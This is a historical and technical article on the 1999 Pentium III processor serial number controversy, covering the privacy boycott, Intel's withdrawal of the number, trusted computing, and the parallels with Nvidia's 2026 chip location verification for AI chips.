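# The Pentium III serial number, trusted computing and the reaction to chip identities

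## What it means for a chip to identify itself

In January 1999 Intel, the world's largest microprocessor maker, announced that each Pentium III would carry a processor serial number (PSN), a unique number that software could read. Three privacy groups organised a boycott within four hours, according to Tech Monitor, and Intel left the number out of the Pentium 4, released in late 2000. A second dispute started in 2002 over trusted computing, an industry programme to give ordinary PCs protected storage for cryptographic keys and a way to prove to outsiders what software they are running. Critics objected most to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds keys and records which software a computer started, and to Palladium, Microsoft's plan for a protected part of Windows.

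Chip identity has become an issue again with AI chips. The United States restricts their sale to China, smugglers get around the restrictions, and by the start of December 2026 Nvidia had said that it would require some foreign cloud companies to run software that verifies which chips they hold and where. Campaigners in 1999 feared roughly this, a chip that reports to someone other than its buyer, though the buyers are now data-centre operators rather than households. How relevant the old disputes are to the new one depends partly on what "chip identity" means, and people use the term for at least four different things.

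### Four things called a chip identity

The simplest identifier is a number printed on the chip's package or on a sticker. Only someone holding the chip can read it, which protects privacy but makes enforcement harder, and a sticker is easy to move. In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice announced an indictment over servers allegedly bound for China (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors allege that cameras filmed one defendant and an accomplice using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto dummy servers, which later fooled a Commerce Department audit. Those stickers identified servers rather than chips, but a sticker on a chip has the same weakness.

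If software can read a serial number, nobody has to handle the machine to get it. In the notes to its control program for the processor serial number (PSN), Intel (1999) compared the PSN to a conventional serial number, except that a program could read it and the owner could turn that reading off. Intel also said, in a Q&A quoted in *Intel Pentium III* (Shimpi, 1999), that the number was in the silicon rather than on the exterior. It was 96 bits long, and a program could read it with an ordinary processor instruction.

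A private key, by contrast, is a secret number that stays inside the chip, which uses it to sign messages. A matching public key, which the maker can hand out freely, lets anyone check the signature without learning the secret. Each TPM has such a pair, the endorsement key, and Nvidia's recent AI chips also hold keys for signing.

The last of the four is an entry in a registry kept outside the chip. A serial number means little until someone records who owns it, where the machine is or whether it was stolen. Intel promised in 1999 not to keep a list of which number went to which consumer. In *Intel's Processor ID*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) argued that the one good use for the number was a list of stolen processors. He wrote that hijackers were stealing truckloads of Pentium IIs, sometimes killing the drivers, and that a database of stolen numbers would destroy the market for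 them because buyers could look up a chip as they would a car. His proposal works even though software can misreport the number, because a buyer who has the chip can read it on a trusted machine, which a remote website cannot do.

### Why a number can be copied and a signed answer cannot

Suppose an online bookshop has recorded that Anna's computer has the number 4F219C (a real PSN is much longer). When she logs in, the shop sends her PC a small program that reads the number and reports it. A thief who has her password then needs only this number to log in as her. He can get it from any other site that has collected it, then change the software on his own PC to report 4F219C regardless of its processor. The shop can't tell the two PCs apart because it receives the same number from both. Schneier compared this to an identity card that the merchant isn't allowed to examine, so he has to ask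 for the number and accept the customer's answer.

Now Anna's chip has a private key, and the shop has the matching public key. At each login the shop picks a new random number *r* and sends it to the chip as a challenge. The chip returns a signature *s* = Sign(private key, *r*), and the shop lets her in if Verify(public key, *r*, *s*) is true. A thief who recorded yesterday's exchange has a valid signature for yesterday's number, but it won't work today because the shop sends a different one. If *r* is 128 bits long, the chance that a new challenge repeats a given old one is 1 in 2<sup>128</sup>, which is negligible.

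A correct answer shows only that something holding the key replied just now, not who was at the keyboard. A thief who controls Anna's PC can pass the shop's challenge to her chip and send back the reply. Someone who extracts the key can copy the identity completely. The shop also needs evidence that the public key belongs to a real chip and not to a program imitating one, usually a certificate from the chip's maker.

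Attestation is a statement about a chip's identity or the software it runs, signed by the chip so that a remote party can check it. The PSN was unsigned, so it was not attestation. A statement about software lets a remote company refuse to deal with a computer whose owner has changed its programs, which the chip's identity alone would not allow.

Linkability is the ability to tell, without knowing anyone's name, that two records or sessions came from the same chip. Gladman (1999), writing for the British group Cyber-Rights & Cyber-Liberties, pointed out that a site that reads the processor's number can connect the pseudonyms a person uses from one PC, and that in some countries pseudonyms let people speak about politics without fear of persecution. *Privacy Considerations for the Use of Hardware Serial Numbers* (Moore, 1999), a draft for the body that writes the internet's technical standards,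 described a laptop whose hardware number forms part of its network address. An eavesdropper could follow the laptop, and probably its owner, from place to place even if the owner encrypted everything.

Replacing a serial number with a cryptographic key prevents forgery but, other things equal, makes the linking problem worse. A public key is itself a unique number, and because nobody else can prove possession of the matching private key, a record tied to it is stronger evidence than one tied to a PSN. Cryptographers later designed direct anonymous attestation, which lets a TPM prove that it is genuine without revealing which TPM it is. This is of little use to an official hunting for one smuggled chip, who needs to link records to that particular chip.

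Owner control means the owner's power to decide whether a chip's identity can be read, by whom and for what purpose. Intel claimed in its notes that its control program let people choose which programs and websites could read the PSN, but the notes describe a single switch for the whole machine, with a restart needed to turn the number back on. The closest thing to a choice between websites was the browser's usual warning before it downloaded a program. The owner is also not always the person at risk. They are usually the same person at home, but in an office the employer owns the PC, and in a data centre the cloud company owns the chips that run its customers' work.

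### What computers already carried in 1999

Software vendors had long used identifying numbers in computers to tie a licence to one machine, a practice that Network World's *Identify the user, not the processor* (1999) traced back to mainframes. An appendix to Globetrotter's *FLEXlm End User Manual* (1998) lists the identifiers that one licensing system, FLEXlm, accepted. On workstations from Sun, HP, Silicon Graphics and IBM, it used a 32-bit host number. On Linux machines and DEC's Alpha workstations, it used the network card's 48-bit address. On Windows, it could use the network card's address, the serial number of the disk volume or a dongle, a small hardware key that plugged into the printer port.

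All of these had weaknesses as identities. Sun's host number duplicated part of the network card's address. According to *IDPROM Overview*, a reference page on Sun hardware, it consisted of a machine-type code followed by the last three bytes of the network address. In the manual's example, 170a3472, the first two digits would be the machine type and the other six the end of the address. A volume serial number changes when the owner reformats the disk. Moore noted that some users could set a network card's address to a value they chose. Honest users had trouble too, because replacing a workstation's processor board could change its host number, and the customer then had to ask the vendor for a new licence file.

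The PSN differed from earlier identifiers in its reach. The InformationWeek columnist Fred Langa conceded that some workstation makers already had similar functions and that companies found them useful for keeping track of equipment, but he objected that Intel meant to put a number on every chip and ship it switched on. Intel's market share made this significant. In a complaint of June 1998, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) put that share at about 80 per cent of the general-purpose microprocessor market by value. A home PC that reached the internet through a modem often had no network card and therefore no card address. With a Pentium III, it would have had an identifier that was in the same format as every other Pentium III's, could be read in the same way, and stayed the same when the disk or network card was replaced.

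"Nearly every new PC" was still a forecast in January 1999, and the 80 per cent figure measures money rather than the number of machines. The number also identified a processor rather than a person. This was Network World's main complaint, because people share computers and move between them, so a shop that wants to know who its customer is learns only which processor was used. Intel acknowledged this limit in an application note, which said that the number could help to identify a user if combined with "other qualifiers". The limit protects privacy less than it might seem to, since most websites that sell things already have a name and an address to combine with the number.

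### Four questions to ask of any scheme

The technology alone does not settle whether an identity is harmless. It helps to ask the same four questions each time:

1. Who can read the identity?
2. Who can turn it off?
3. Who keeps the records?
4. What happens to someone who refuses?

The press of 1999 was partly wrong about how the Pentium III's serial number was read. *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside*, a news item from the American Civil Liberties Union, repeated a newspaper's account that the PC would send out its number whenever it was online. Intel denied this in *Intel Processor Serial Number Q&A for OEMs* (High, 2000), a briefing that gave PC makers answers to expected press questions. It said that the number was passive and that a website had to send a program to the PC to fetch it. Intel was right about the mechanism, but anyone who accepted the download gave the number away, and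 programs already on the PC could read it without asking the user.

Customers who use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool install a program that collects information about each chip, including its location, and sends it to a dashboard on Nvidia's cloud, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Jacobs took this to mean that Nvidia can see when its chips turn up somewhere they should not be. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported instead that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. The difference is important, but the press accounts do not settle it.

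Turning off a chip's identity is different from turning off the chip. Pentium III owners could turn off the serial number through Intel's control program or a setting in the BIOS, the built-in software that starts a PC. A kill switch would let an outsider disable the chip remotely. According to Jacobs, Nvidia's software has no kill switch. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that China's cybersecurity regulator has nevertheless questioned Nvidia about backdoors, hidden ways for an outsider to read from or control a device. Nvidia denies that its chips have any. Reuters' *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) cited software experts who thought Nvidia could check locations without weakening the chips' security.

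Intel promised to keep no list of consumers, but any website could build its own. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, one of the groups behind the boycott, warned that companies could combine their lists without the user's knowledge. With AI chips, the government agency that will use the identifying information is known in advance. Fleet Intelligence will support audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*.

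The answer to the question about refusal has changed most. A Pentium III owner who left the serial number off lost, at worst, access to services that required it. Nvidia's tool was also optional at first, so Jacobs doubted that it would do much against smuggling. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia then required enrolment from cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to scarce chips. The requirement now covers neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. This makes it a mandatory chip identity, meaning that a law or contract requires a chip to identify itself to someone other than its owner. The consequences of breaking the rule are unclear because, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted, Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties.

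### From 1999 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January 1999 | Intel announces the PSN; privacy groups organise a boycott the same day |
| End of February 1999 | The Pentium III goes on sale |
| Late 2000 | Intel launches the Pentium 4 without the number |
| 2002 | Microsoft's Palladium plan becomes public |
| 2003 | Microsoft renames Palladium the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base |
| October 2021 | Microsoft releases Windows 11, which officially requires a TPM |
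| December 2025 | Reuters reports that Nvidia has built location checks for its AI chips |
| March 2026 | US prosecutors announce charges in the server-smuggling case |
| 16 November 2026 | The Commerce Department announces a rule on remote access to restricted chips |
| By 1 December 2026 | Nvidia says that non-US neoclouds must use Fleet Intelligence |

There is less evidence about public reaction than the outcry of 1999 suggests. High's briefing reported a hundred or more queries a day about privacy, compared with thousands a day over an arithmetic flaw in the Pentium in 1994, when the internet had about a tenth as many users. Langa asked readers of Windows Magazine for their views and got hundreds of posts. Virtually all were hostile, and most vowed to buy from Intel's rival AMD unless Intel removed the number or let owners disable it in hardware. Intel had an interest in a low count,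 and people who write in to a magazine are not a representative sample. Neither figure shows what people went on to buy. Sales and adoption figures come closer, but buyers may have put up with something they would not have chosen. Technical tests can show that an off switch fails, but not that anybody cared, and a cryptographic proof covers a chip's design but not its manufacture. Government reports often contain advice that no one enforced. Nvidia's mandate is so recent that most public information about it comes from the company's own announcement.

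The cases are also few and famous, so someone who reasons only from the Pentium III will probably overestimate how often a chip identity causes a revolt. Sun's host numbers tied software to machines without any boycott on that scale, and Intel later put a largely equivalent number into some of its processors with little public notice. The two big disputes also concerned home PCs, whose owners could buy a different brand or leave a switch off. A neocloud that needs Nvidia's chips is less able to refuse, and a government that distrusts them has options that no household had.

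## The Pentium III serial number from announcement to withdrawal, 1999 to 2000

Intel announced the processor serial number on 20 January 1999. On 25 January, clearly in response to protest, it agreed to switch the number off by default. By the end of April 2000 it had decided to leave the number out of Willamette, the design it later sold as the Pentium 4. The reason for this second decision is harder to establish, because an anonymous insider attributed it to concern about the company's reputation, Intel's spokesmen denied this, and hardly anyone seems to have been using the number anyway.

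### What Intel announced

Patrick Gelsinger, the senior vice president in charge of Intel's desktop chips, presented the serial number at the RSA Data Security Conference. According to Tom's Hardware's *Latest News from AMD and Intel*, it would come with a hardware random number generator that used thermal noise in a resistor. Encryption software needs unpredictable numbers to make keys, so the generator was arguably the more useful security feature, and it did not identify anyone.

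Intel suggested that online shops could check the serial number as well as a customer's password, and that companies' IT departments could use it to keep track of their PCs. CNN's *Privacy groups to announce boycott of Intel products* (1999) reported that it could also prevent people from installing one copy of a program on several machines. Schneier listed digital content protection, which controls the copying of material such as music and films, among Intel's aims. Network World reported that Intel had also suggested tracing stolen chips, but Gladman's paper for Cyber-Rights & Cyber-Liberties concluded that Intel did not seem to be pursuing this.

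Tom Waldrop, an Intel spokesman, told the Boston Herald (1999) that many customers had been asking for the feature for years. He probably meant companies, since he said a few weeks later that Intel expected corporations to be the keenest users, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New computer chip*. Intel could have met that demand by activating the number only in business PCs, but it planned to ship every Pentium III with the number on. An owner could turn it off, but it came back on each time the computer restarted. Some people inside Intel had lobbied hard against this default, according to The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN*.

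Intel also said it would encourage websites and programmers to warn people whenever they retrieved the number, the South China Morning Post reported. Nothing in the chip enforced such warnings.

### The boycott and Intel's first concession

Edward Markey, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' consumer protection subcommittee, urged Intel on Friday 22 January to reconsider. On Monday 25 January, three groups called for a boycott of Intel products until the company disabled the number. They were the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in Washington, Privacy International in London, and Junkbusters, a New Jersey company that lobbied on technology issues. The groups publicised the boycott with a parody of the "Intel Inside" logo that kept the swirl but read "Big Brother Inside". The Christian Science Monitor called the campaign the first broad boycott of a product over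 privacy.

The Associated Press, in *Intel to change Pentium III due to privacy concerns* (1999), reported that the groups launched the boycott on 25 January and that Intel conceded four hours later the same day. Other news reports from that day agree on the date. Tech Monitor reported that the groups organised the boycott within four hours of Intel's announcement on 20 January, but it probably mixed up the two events.

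The organisers objected mainly that the number would be the same everywhere and would never change. Websites already tracked visitors with cookies, small files that a site stores on the user's computer. But *Privacy rights threatened by Intel's new computer chip* (World Socialist Web Site, 1999) explained that one company could not read another's cookies and that users could delete them. Jason Catlett, the president of Junkbusters, compared the serial number to the Social Security number, which American credit bureaus and marketing companies use to combine records about a person. He called the chips Intel had already made "toxic hardware" and said Intel should destroy them.

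Intel gave way that afternoon. It promised free software that would keep the number off, and it made "off" the default for chips it had not yet made and distributed. Anyone who wanted the number on would have to turn it on and restart the computer. The concession was easy to make because Intel did not need to redesign the chip, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel to Let Users Permanently Disable Tracking*.

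Howard High, an Intel spokesman, said the company had decided on the change that morning, after meeting Junkbusters and EPIC the week before. He told Computerworld New Zealand that Intel did not want the number on by default for people who knew little about technology. In CNNfn's *Intel reacts to privacy issue* (1999), he described the default as "a fairly consistent concern" that Intel had now addressed.

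It is less clear that the boycott itself made Intel give way. Another spokesman, Chuck Mulloy, had told CNN the night before that Intel had been talking to Junkbusters for several weeks, and Markey had already intervened. Intel also had bad memories of a similar episode, the Pentium's arithmetic flaw in 1994. In *Intel Chip ID and Privacy* (1999), Brand, a columnist for the Newtown Bee in Connecticut, recalled that Intel's then chief executive had at first dismissed the flaw as unimportant, and that the company ended up with a full recall. The boycott may have had more effect on the timing of Intel's decision than on the decision itself.

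Markey declared a great victory for consumers. The organisers called the concession "one small step" and continued the boycott. David Banisar, a lawyer at EPIC, pointed out that a website could still refuse entry to anyone who did not disclose the number. Critics told The Christian Science Monitor that few people would have the patience to restart their computers every time they wanted to change the setting. So even though the number was off by default, someone who used even one site that required it would probably leave it on, and every other site could then request it.

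On 28 January, Intel executives met the boycott organisers for two hours without changing their minds. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had not joined the boycott, but on the same day it wrote to Craig Barrett, Intel's chief executive, together with the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), Consumer Action and Private Citizen. In the letter, which the ACLU published, the groups said they shared Intel's goal of better online security and wanted to discuss other ways to achieve it, but they asked Intel to revisit its plan. They wrote that "whether the default is on or off", the number could turn a largely anonymous web into one where people had to identify themselves.

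### An Arizona bill and a launch

Brand reported on 12 February that Steve May, a Republican state representative in Arizona, planned a bill to ban the sale and manufacture of Pentium III chips in the state. The bill would also have stopped state agencies from buying computers or processors with serial numbers. As Brand noted, Sun Microsystems already put serial numbers on its UltraSparc processors, so the purchasing ban would have affected more companies than Intel. Brand described a plan rather than a filed bill, so his report is weak evidence that the legislature ever considered a ban.

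The organisers meanwhile threatened to extend the boycott to any PC maker that sold machines with the number. PC makers were sensible targets because they controlled the setting that Intel had promised to change. At a preview of the chip on 17 February, Intel said that many makers of consumer PCs were shipping the software with the number off by default, but that the software was not an issue for corporate users. Catlett accused Intel of "sleight of hand", since it had never been in a position to promise how PCs would arrive. High replied that every PC maker would have the software, on the hard disk or on a CD, according to CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999). Both were right, since Intel could supply the software but could not guarantee that a buyer would find it installed.

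On 22 February the German magazine c't reported that a program could turn the number back on without the owner's knowledge, which Intel disputed. Gelsinger defended the number to reporters the next day. He said Intel had no hidden agenda and people could use any feature well or badly, according to The Register's *Intel stresses four Ss in style counsel* (1999). He called the number "a little chip feature that's turned into a discussion". Intel was also selling the Pentium III as a chip for the internet, and a press release that ITWeb published as *Intel sees one trillion dollars in industry e-commerce revenues by 2002* (1999) described the number as a technology for the internet's security needs. The chip went on sale on 26 February.

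### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

CDT took the matter to the FTC on launch day, along with Consumer Action, Private Citizen and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. EPIC had been drafting a request of its own for a recall. According to the World Socialist Web Site, CDT and its allies asked the FTC for three things:

- an order to Intel to stop shipments
- an order to PC makers to turn the number off securely in the chips they already had
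- an inquiry into the privacy issues

The groups accused Intel of unfair and deceptive trade practices, both of which the FTC polices under its founding statute. Broadly, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. According to Tech Monitor, the groups argued that Intel had deceived people by promoting the number as a security feature without mentioning privacy. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

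Intel's best defence against the charge of unfairness was the off switch, because people could avoid the harm by turning the number off. That defence was much weaker if software could secretly turn the number back on, or if PC makers shipped PCs with it on. The chip had only just gone on sale, so the groups could not point to people whom the number had already hurt. The law also covers likely harm, but to show that, they had to forecast what websites would do.

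In April, CDT and Consumer Action filed more material, this time with the Gay and Lesbian Alliance Against Defamation, which feared that hate groups could use the number to find its members. Ari Schwartz of CDT said that the FTC had asked for clarification, according to Computerworld New Zealand's *Pentium III serial number protest gains*. The groups now specified the harms they expected, including exposure of health information and easier stalking of children. They also argued that no similar hardware was meant to identify computers and people for commercial purposes. That claim was overstated, since software vendors had been tying licences to workstation host numbers for years, although those numbers were not meant for websites.

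The FTC apparently never acted on the complaint. Its spokeswoman said that the agency discloses its response to a complaint only if it takes action, so its silence is consistent with having dropped the matter. Schwartz had hoped for a ruling as part of the FTC's existing antitrust case against Intel. That case ended on 3 August 1999 with a consent order that restricted Intel's power to withhold technical information from customers. The FTC's summary, *In the Matter of Intel Corporation, a corporation*, does not mention serial numbers.

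### Intel's case to PC makers

Intel set out its defence most fully in the question-and-answer briefing that High prepared on 3 March 1999 and Intel sent to PC makers two days later. High presented the number as a "first step" towards secure hardware and as a supplement to passwords and user names. He wrote that most PC makers had followed Intel's suggestion to add a switch in the BIOS, and that some planned to ship consumer PCs with the switch off. Companies' IT departments could often choose the setting themselves. Tech Monitor had reported that IBM intended to disable the number in the BIOS.

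High's main argument was that the owner should decide. This is reasonable for an office inventory tool, since the employer owns the machines and benefits from the number. It works less well when a website requires the number for entry, because the owner must then choose between privacy and the service. The ACLU and its allies had made that objection in January, and High did not answer it.

He also described the boycott organisers as "three of the more extreme privacy organizations" and said that Intel was still talking to mainstream ones. But the groups disagreed much more about tactics than about the number itself. The ACLU and CDT had asked Intel to reconsider even with the number turned off, and CDT had just taken the matter to the FTC.

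High gave a technical answer to the FTC complaint, writing that only the FTC can file a formal complaint, so CDT had merely asked for an investigation. He added that Intel had been very open about the number and its uses. Openness helps to answer a charge of deception but does much less to answer one of unfairness, because people may be unable to avoid a harm they know about.

### The Fourth Amendment argument

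Dery and Fox (2000) made a constitutional argument against the number in *Chipping Away at the Boundaries of Privacy*, published in the Georgia State University Law Review. They linked the number to the erosion of privacy expectations under the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable government searches. The argument seems at first not to apply, since the amendment does not bind private companies like Intel and the websites.

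Since *Katz v. United States* in 1967, American courts have decided what counts as a search by asking whether a person expected privacy and whether society accepts that expectation as reasonable. If computers routinely identify themselves, it becomes harder to argue that anyone reasonably expects to be anonymous online. A private company's design choice can thus weaken people's protection against the police without any change in the law.

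In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the phone numbers they dial, because they give those numbers to the phone company. By the same reasoning, a person who let a shop read their processor's serial number would have had little protection if the police later asked the shop for its records.

A good reply to this is that courts do not have to treat whatever is technically common as reasonable. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the phone-number rule to long records of where a mobile phone had been. A court could have protected detailed browsing records in the same way. But *Carpenter* came almost two decades later, so a lawyer in 2000 could not have counted on it.

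### Intel drops the number

On 26 April 2000 an anonymous Intel source told Declan McCullagh, a reporter for Wired, that Intel's Willamette chip would have no serial number and that the engineers already knew. A management committee had reportedly decided this after hearing objections from marketing, privacy and engineering staff. McCullagh (2000) also reported in *Intel Nixes Chip-Tracking ID* that Intel had left out hardware support for digital certificates, which banks and finance companies would have liked.

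Intel soon confirmed the decision. On 28 April, *Intel disables ID tracking in chips* (McCoy, 2000) reported that the company planned to remove the number from its next PC processor and from later ones. Intel spokesman George Alfs said that the Pentium III, which people had boycotted, would keep the number, according to Nextgov's *Intel*.

The decision seems to have come late. The Register found that Intel had posted a paper promoting the number on its website about ten days before the official confirmation. The Register guessed that the circuitry was already part of Willamette and that Intel would fill the number with zeros so that programs looking for it would not crash.

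### Why Intel dropped it

McCullagh's source said that the gains from the planned security features "were not sufficient to overcome the bad rep" they would give Intel. This is the best evidence that privacy pressure mattered, because it comes from inside the company and describes who made the decision and how. But it comes from one anonymous person, who may not have been in the room, since McCullagh wrote that the committee "reportedly" decided. The source attributed the decision to both the bad publicity and the small gains, so it is unclear how much bad publicity Intel would have tolerated for a feature that people used.

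Intel's official explanation for withdrawing the serial number was that better technologies were emerging. Its British spokesman pointed to the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, the industry group behind the Trusted Platform Module, and an insider listed digital certificates, smartcards, digital signatures, network card addresses and biometrics. The Register objected that all of these existed before the serial number. The objection is fair for the technologies the insider listed, but the alliance formed only in 1999, after Intel announced the number. A chip that signs its answers would also have fixed the number's main technical weakness, which was that anyone could copy it.

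If McCullagh's source was right, Intel also left hardware certificates out of Willamette, which doesn't fit the official explanation well. If Intel had dropped the serial number simply because stronger identification was better, it should have wanted to keep the certificates. Perhaps it meant to put them in a separate chip. When The Register asked whether pressure from privacy groups had made Intel drop the number, the official answer was no, but the spokesman then admitted to "an element of negativity" around serial numbers.

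A third explanation is that nobody used the serial number. Another Intel spokesman told The Register that security companies had not adopted it, although some people who managed corporate PCs might use it. A Microsoft spokesman said that the company had never used it and did not know of any software company that had. These statements are more credible than Intel's denial, because Intel had no reason to publicize its feature's failure and Microsoft had little stake in the matter.

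But the lack of use probably resulted partly from the protest. Suppose that a fifth of an online shop's customers had a Pentium III and that a tenth of those had turned the number on. The shop could read it from only 2 per cent of its customers. It would need another way to check the rest, which it might as well use for everyone. With the number on by default, the shop could have read it from nearly 20 per cent, and from more each year as people replaced their PCs. These figures are invented, but the default would make a large difference under most plausible ones.

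Oram (1999), in *Intel Flap Raises Challenges Concerning Privacy and Authentication*, predicted that the number would be most useful for enforcing software licences, but that most companies would not try it "because the public just won't stand for it". If he was right, software companies stayed away partly because they had seen what happened to Intel.

The number might have failed even without the protest. As Schneier had pointed out, a thief could imitate it, so a shop had little reason to use it against fraud, the purpose Intel advertised. But it would probably still have worked quite well for tracking, as the critics feared, because an advertiser building profiles can tolerate a few forged numbers as long as most people don't bother to forge them.

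### Did the boycott cost Intel sales?

There is no good evidence that the outcry reduced sales of the Pentium III. Two weeks after the launch, The Buffalo News (1999) reported that it had apparently not affected sales and that, according to a company official, the chip was selling slightly ahead of Intel's forecasts. The official had an obvious interest in saying so, two weeks is a short time, and Intel could have lowered its forecasts to allow for the protest. Still, the official would have had difficulty describing a large loss of sales this way.

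The newspaper also noted that most PC buyers were businesses, which worried less about privacy. A household boycott would therefore be hard to detect in Intel's total sales. If households bought 40 per cent of the chips and one household in fifty refused, Intel would have lost 0.8 per cent of its sales, well within the normal error of a forecast. The share price is even weaker evidence of the boycott's effect, but it rose by 3/16 of a dollar that day, to just over $129.

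The organisers asked shoppers to buy PCs with AMD's K6-III chip, which had no serial number. But AMD did not rule out adding one. Its spokeswoman said that the company was concerned about privacy but was still evaluating the alternatives. The boycott would also not be the obvious reason for any customers AMD gained in 1999. Gelsinger admitted that February that AMD had already taken market share in 1998 because Intel had mishandled its cheap Celeron chips.

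The boycott probably influenced Intel through its reputation rather than through lost revenue. That is enough to explain why the company changed a default within hours, since the change cost it almost nothing. Dropping the number from Willamette fifteen months later also cost little, because so few people were using it. The episode therefore does not show whether public anger could have forced Intel to give up a feature that earned it a lot of money, or one that a government required.

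A single case also cannot show how much the protest and the lack of use each contributed to the withdrawal, because the protest helped to cause the lack of use. The committee's minutes would help, as would a comparison with a similar chip that nobody protested against. Intel later provided something close to that comparison when it put serial numbers into some server processors.

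## Technical tests of the serial number: could it be switched off, and could it be trusted?

Intel answered most privacy complaints by pointing out that owners could turn the number off. The switch inside the chip seems to have worked as Intel described. The Windows program that operated it was weaker, because other software could read the number before that program started or between its checks. The BIOS setting was much harder to bypass, but Intel advised PC makers to leave the number on in the BIOS. Even with the number on, online shops couldn't tell whether the number a PC reported was really its own.

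### How software read the number

The Pentium III returned its number through CPUID, an instruction that programs already used to find out what kind of processor they were running on. Intel (1999) explained the procedure in an application note for programmers. A program put the value 1 into one of the processor's registers, the small stores that hold the values it is working on, and ran CPUID. It got back a 32-bit "processor signature", which gives the chip's type, family, model and revision. It then put in the value 3, ran CPUID again and got two more 32-bit pieces. The serial number was the three pieces joined end to end:

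96-bit PSN = signature (32 bits) + middle piece (32 bits) + last piece (32 bits)

Intel asked programmers to display the result as six groups of four hexadecimal digits. Chips of the same model and revision had the same signature, so only the last 64 bits distinguished one from another. Because the first Pentium IIIs were family 6, model 7, their numbers all began with 0000-067.

Sixty-four bits allow about 18 billion billion different values, far more than Intel needed, but Intel still warned programmers not to assume that a number was unique. A processor running outside its specification, for instance because its owner had sped it up, might report the wrong number, which could match another PC's. A shop that relied on the number would therefore occasionally have turned away an honest customer.

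Any program could read the serial number with the CPUID instruction, without special permission. Disabling the number meant setting a bit in a control register that only the BIOS, the operating system or a driver could write to. Once the bit was set, CPUID behaved as if the chip had no serial number. No instruction could clear the bit, so it stayed set until the next processor reset.

The signature stayed readable even when the serial number was switched off. A program could therefore recognise a Pentium III, find no serial number and conclude that someone had disabled it. A software company or website could then easily refuse service to anyone who had switched it off, as the boycott organisers feared.

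### The Windows utility and the BIOS setting

Intel's control utility ran from the Windows Start-up folder. It turned the serial number off by setting the bit each time the PC started, unless the owner had chosen otherwise. A small icon showed whether the number was on. Until someone installed the utility, the number was on, and Intel wrote in its notes to the program that the "vast majority" of Pentium III computers shipped with it on.

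The BIOS could set the same bit before Windows loaded. Intel suggested that PC makers add this option but leave the number on, according to Computerworld's *Chip ID number continues to plague Intel*. Intel reasoned that changing BIOS settings took more technical skill, and that people who wanted the number shouldn't have to do it. So on a PC set up as Intel recommended, the BIOS left the number on, and it was turned off only after Windows had started.

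High defended the utility in his briefing to PC makers by saying that BIOS menus were text-based, varied from one PC to another and confused many users. This was true, and it was a reason to give owners an easier way to change the setting, but it doesn't explain why the number should have been on by default in the BIOS. Makers could have shipped PCs with it off in the BIOS and left the few people who wanted it to look for the menu. IBM and Dell did ship PCs with the number disabled, according to The Independent's *Network*.

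### Gladman's analysis of the start-up sequence

The clearest account of what the two defaults meant together came from Gladman (1999), in *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature*. He wrote it after Cyber-Rights & Cyber-Liberties had met Intel early that February, and two Intel employees answered his technical questions. He didn't carry out an attack. He took a PC configured as Intel recommended and worked out what would happen when its owner switched it on:

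1. The processor resets, which makes the number readable, and the BIOS leaves it readable.
2. Windows starts, and can read the number whatever the owner has chosen in the utility.
3. Windows runs the start-up components of other installed programs, and any of these can read the number too.
4. The control utility runs and disables the number until the next reset.

A software company that wanted the number could add a start-up component when the owner installed its product, then wait for a restart, which most installations required anyway. Because the number never changed, the component needed to read it only once. The company would still have the number even if the utility's icon correctly showed "off" from then on.

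Gladman thought that the BIOS setting gave much better protection. A program that wanted to defeat it would have to tamper with the BIOS or its stored settings, which could stop the PC from working at all. He summarised his judgement of whom each control would deter in a table, which in substance was this:

| Control | Likely to deter | Unlikely to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Windows utility | Ethical software suppliers | Unethical software suppliers, malicious hackers, virus and worm writers, law enforcement and intelligence agencies |
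| BIOS setting | All software suppliers | Malicious hackers, virus and worm writers, law enforcement and intelligence agencies |

The two rows differ only in the unethical software supplier. This difference is important because such a company could put a component on many PCs through ordinary sales and had a commercial reason to want the number. A virus writer who already controlled someone's PC could usually steal more valuable things, such as passwords.

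Gladman thought it almost certain that reading the number against the owner's wishes would be an offence under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, whichever control the owner had used. But he added that the people most likely to try it were the least likely to respect the law, and that police and intelligence agencies would often be exempt.

His conclusion was more moderate than the boycott organisers'. He didn't object to a serial number in principle, but he wanted home PCs to come with the number off and a BIOS control for it. EPIC wanted the number disabled in hardware until the owner turned it on. Langa quoted its reason, which was much the same as Gladman's: other programs could tamper with a software patch that had to run every time the computer started.

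### The c't finding

Gladman's sequence depended on a restart. On 22 February 1999 c't claimed that software could make the number readable again without one, while the PC was in use. The magazine's processor expert, Andreas Stiller, had found a method that used the Pentium III's power-saving "deep sleep" mode. On some PCs the processor resets when it wakes from this mode. The reset clears the disabling bit, which makes the number readable again.

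Intel's first reply was that c't had only a theory. Its spokesman Tom Waldrop told Computerworld that he didn't think the magazine had "actually done it", and High wrote that c't had admitted as much to Intel, although the magazine's staff were telling reporters the opposite. It is hard to say who was right, but the dispute matters less because High confirmed in his briefing that some PCs reset the processor on waking and that this would turn the number back on "without a complete system reboot". Intel had been telling the public that re-enabling the number required a restart, which was wrong for those PCs.

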